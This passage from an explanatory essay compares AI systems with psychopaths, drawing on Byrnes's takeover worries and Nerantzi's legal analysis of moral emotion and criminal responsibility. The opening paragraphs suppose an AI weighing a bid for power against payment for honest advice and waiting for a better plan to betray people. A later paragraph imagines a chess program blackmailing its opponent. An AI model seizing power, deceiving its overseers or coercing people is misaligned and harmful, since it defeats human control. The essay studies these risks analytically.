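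Byrnes doubts that paying an AI to cooperate would work when people need its honest advice about a danger. Suppose an AI would have a 50 percent chance of taking power if it tried, and failure would be a disaster for it. If it gives honest advice and people follow it, the AI receives a modest payment. If they ignore the advice, the AI suffers the same disaster. Since the AI values power more than the payment, honest advice can be the better choice only if people would follow it more than half the time. Byrnes thinks they might well not do so. A reader disputed his numbers, and an AI that was almost certain people would listen might cooperate.

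Even if the AI cooperated, its caution would protect people only while betrayal remained risky. Fear of failure can restrain someone who doesn't care about others, but less so as his chances of success improve. Byrnes says a ruthless but cautious AI "will just wait until it has a really good plan".

### Where the comparison breaks down

In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025), a legal scholar at the European University Institute, treats the comparison more skeptically than the headlines that inspired the title. She accepts that psychopathic people and some AI systems are both "amoral yet rational", in that they lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can find effective ways to reach their goals. Both can also fake emotions. But she says the comparison isn't literal and applies only to particular kinds of AI and psychopath.

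Among humans, the comparison fits only those who are cold and manipulative but plan sensibly and stay out of trouble, which excludes Cleckley's young woman and many of the impulsive prisoners in studies of psychopathy. Byrnes likewise attributes the laziness and impulsivity of many sociopaths to low arousal, and doesn't expect AI to share them. Nerantzi has in mind AI systems designed to choose the best means to a given goal, so the comparison applies less to a language model that mainly imitates people.

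The lack of moral emotion also has a different cause in AI than in psychopathy. Nerantzi argues that AI lacks these emotions on the grounds that there isn't enough evidence that it can feel anything, whereas psychopathic people are conscious and could have such emotions in principle. Some of the offenders in Meffert's study responded almost normally to other people's pain when they tried to, so therapists may be able to build on an existing ability. Programmers who want an AI to have moral emotions may have to create that ability first.

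Nerantzi also describes both kinds of agent as calculators of their own interest, but this description fits AI less well. She herself points out that AI pursues goals people have assigned to it and can't choose or reconsider them. A chess program that would blackmail its opponent would do so because its designers told it to win and left out the limits that any decent player would observe, not because it is greedy for victory as a fraudster is greedy for money. Psychopathic people may also want excitement or power over others, but an AI needn't have either desire unless its training gives it one.

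In another respect, the danger may be greater than the comparison with psychopathy suggests. Psychopathic people live among others of roughly equal ability, who can avoid them, dismiss them or lock them up. Byrnes worries about AI far more capable than anyone who might try to restrain it. One reader of his February essay noted that ordinary people, who aren't sociopaths, have still done one another enormous harm. An AI with an average person's concern for others might therefore be dangerous if it had far more power than any person has had.

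Nerantzi compares AI with psychopathic people mainly to examine who can be responsible for a crime. Some philosophers excuse psychopathic people because they can't respond emotionally to moral reasons, while others hold them responsible because they are rational enough to explain their actions. Most writers on the subject say that AI isn't responsible for the harm it causes, partly because it lacks moral emotions. If lacking moral emotions is enough to excuse AI, it should also excuse psychopathic people who lack them. Those who think rationality is enough for responsibility should explain why a sufficiently rational AI wouldn't be responsible too.

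The consistency argument is useful even if Nerantzi is wrong about psychopathic people. She relies partly on Blair's early finding that psychopathic people don't distinguish moral rules from conventions, but Aharoni's larger study of prisoners did not support it. If many psychopathic people have more moral understanding and feeling than is commonly assumed, they may be responsible for reasons that don't apply to AI.
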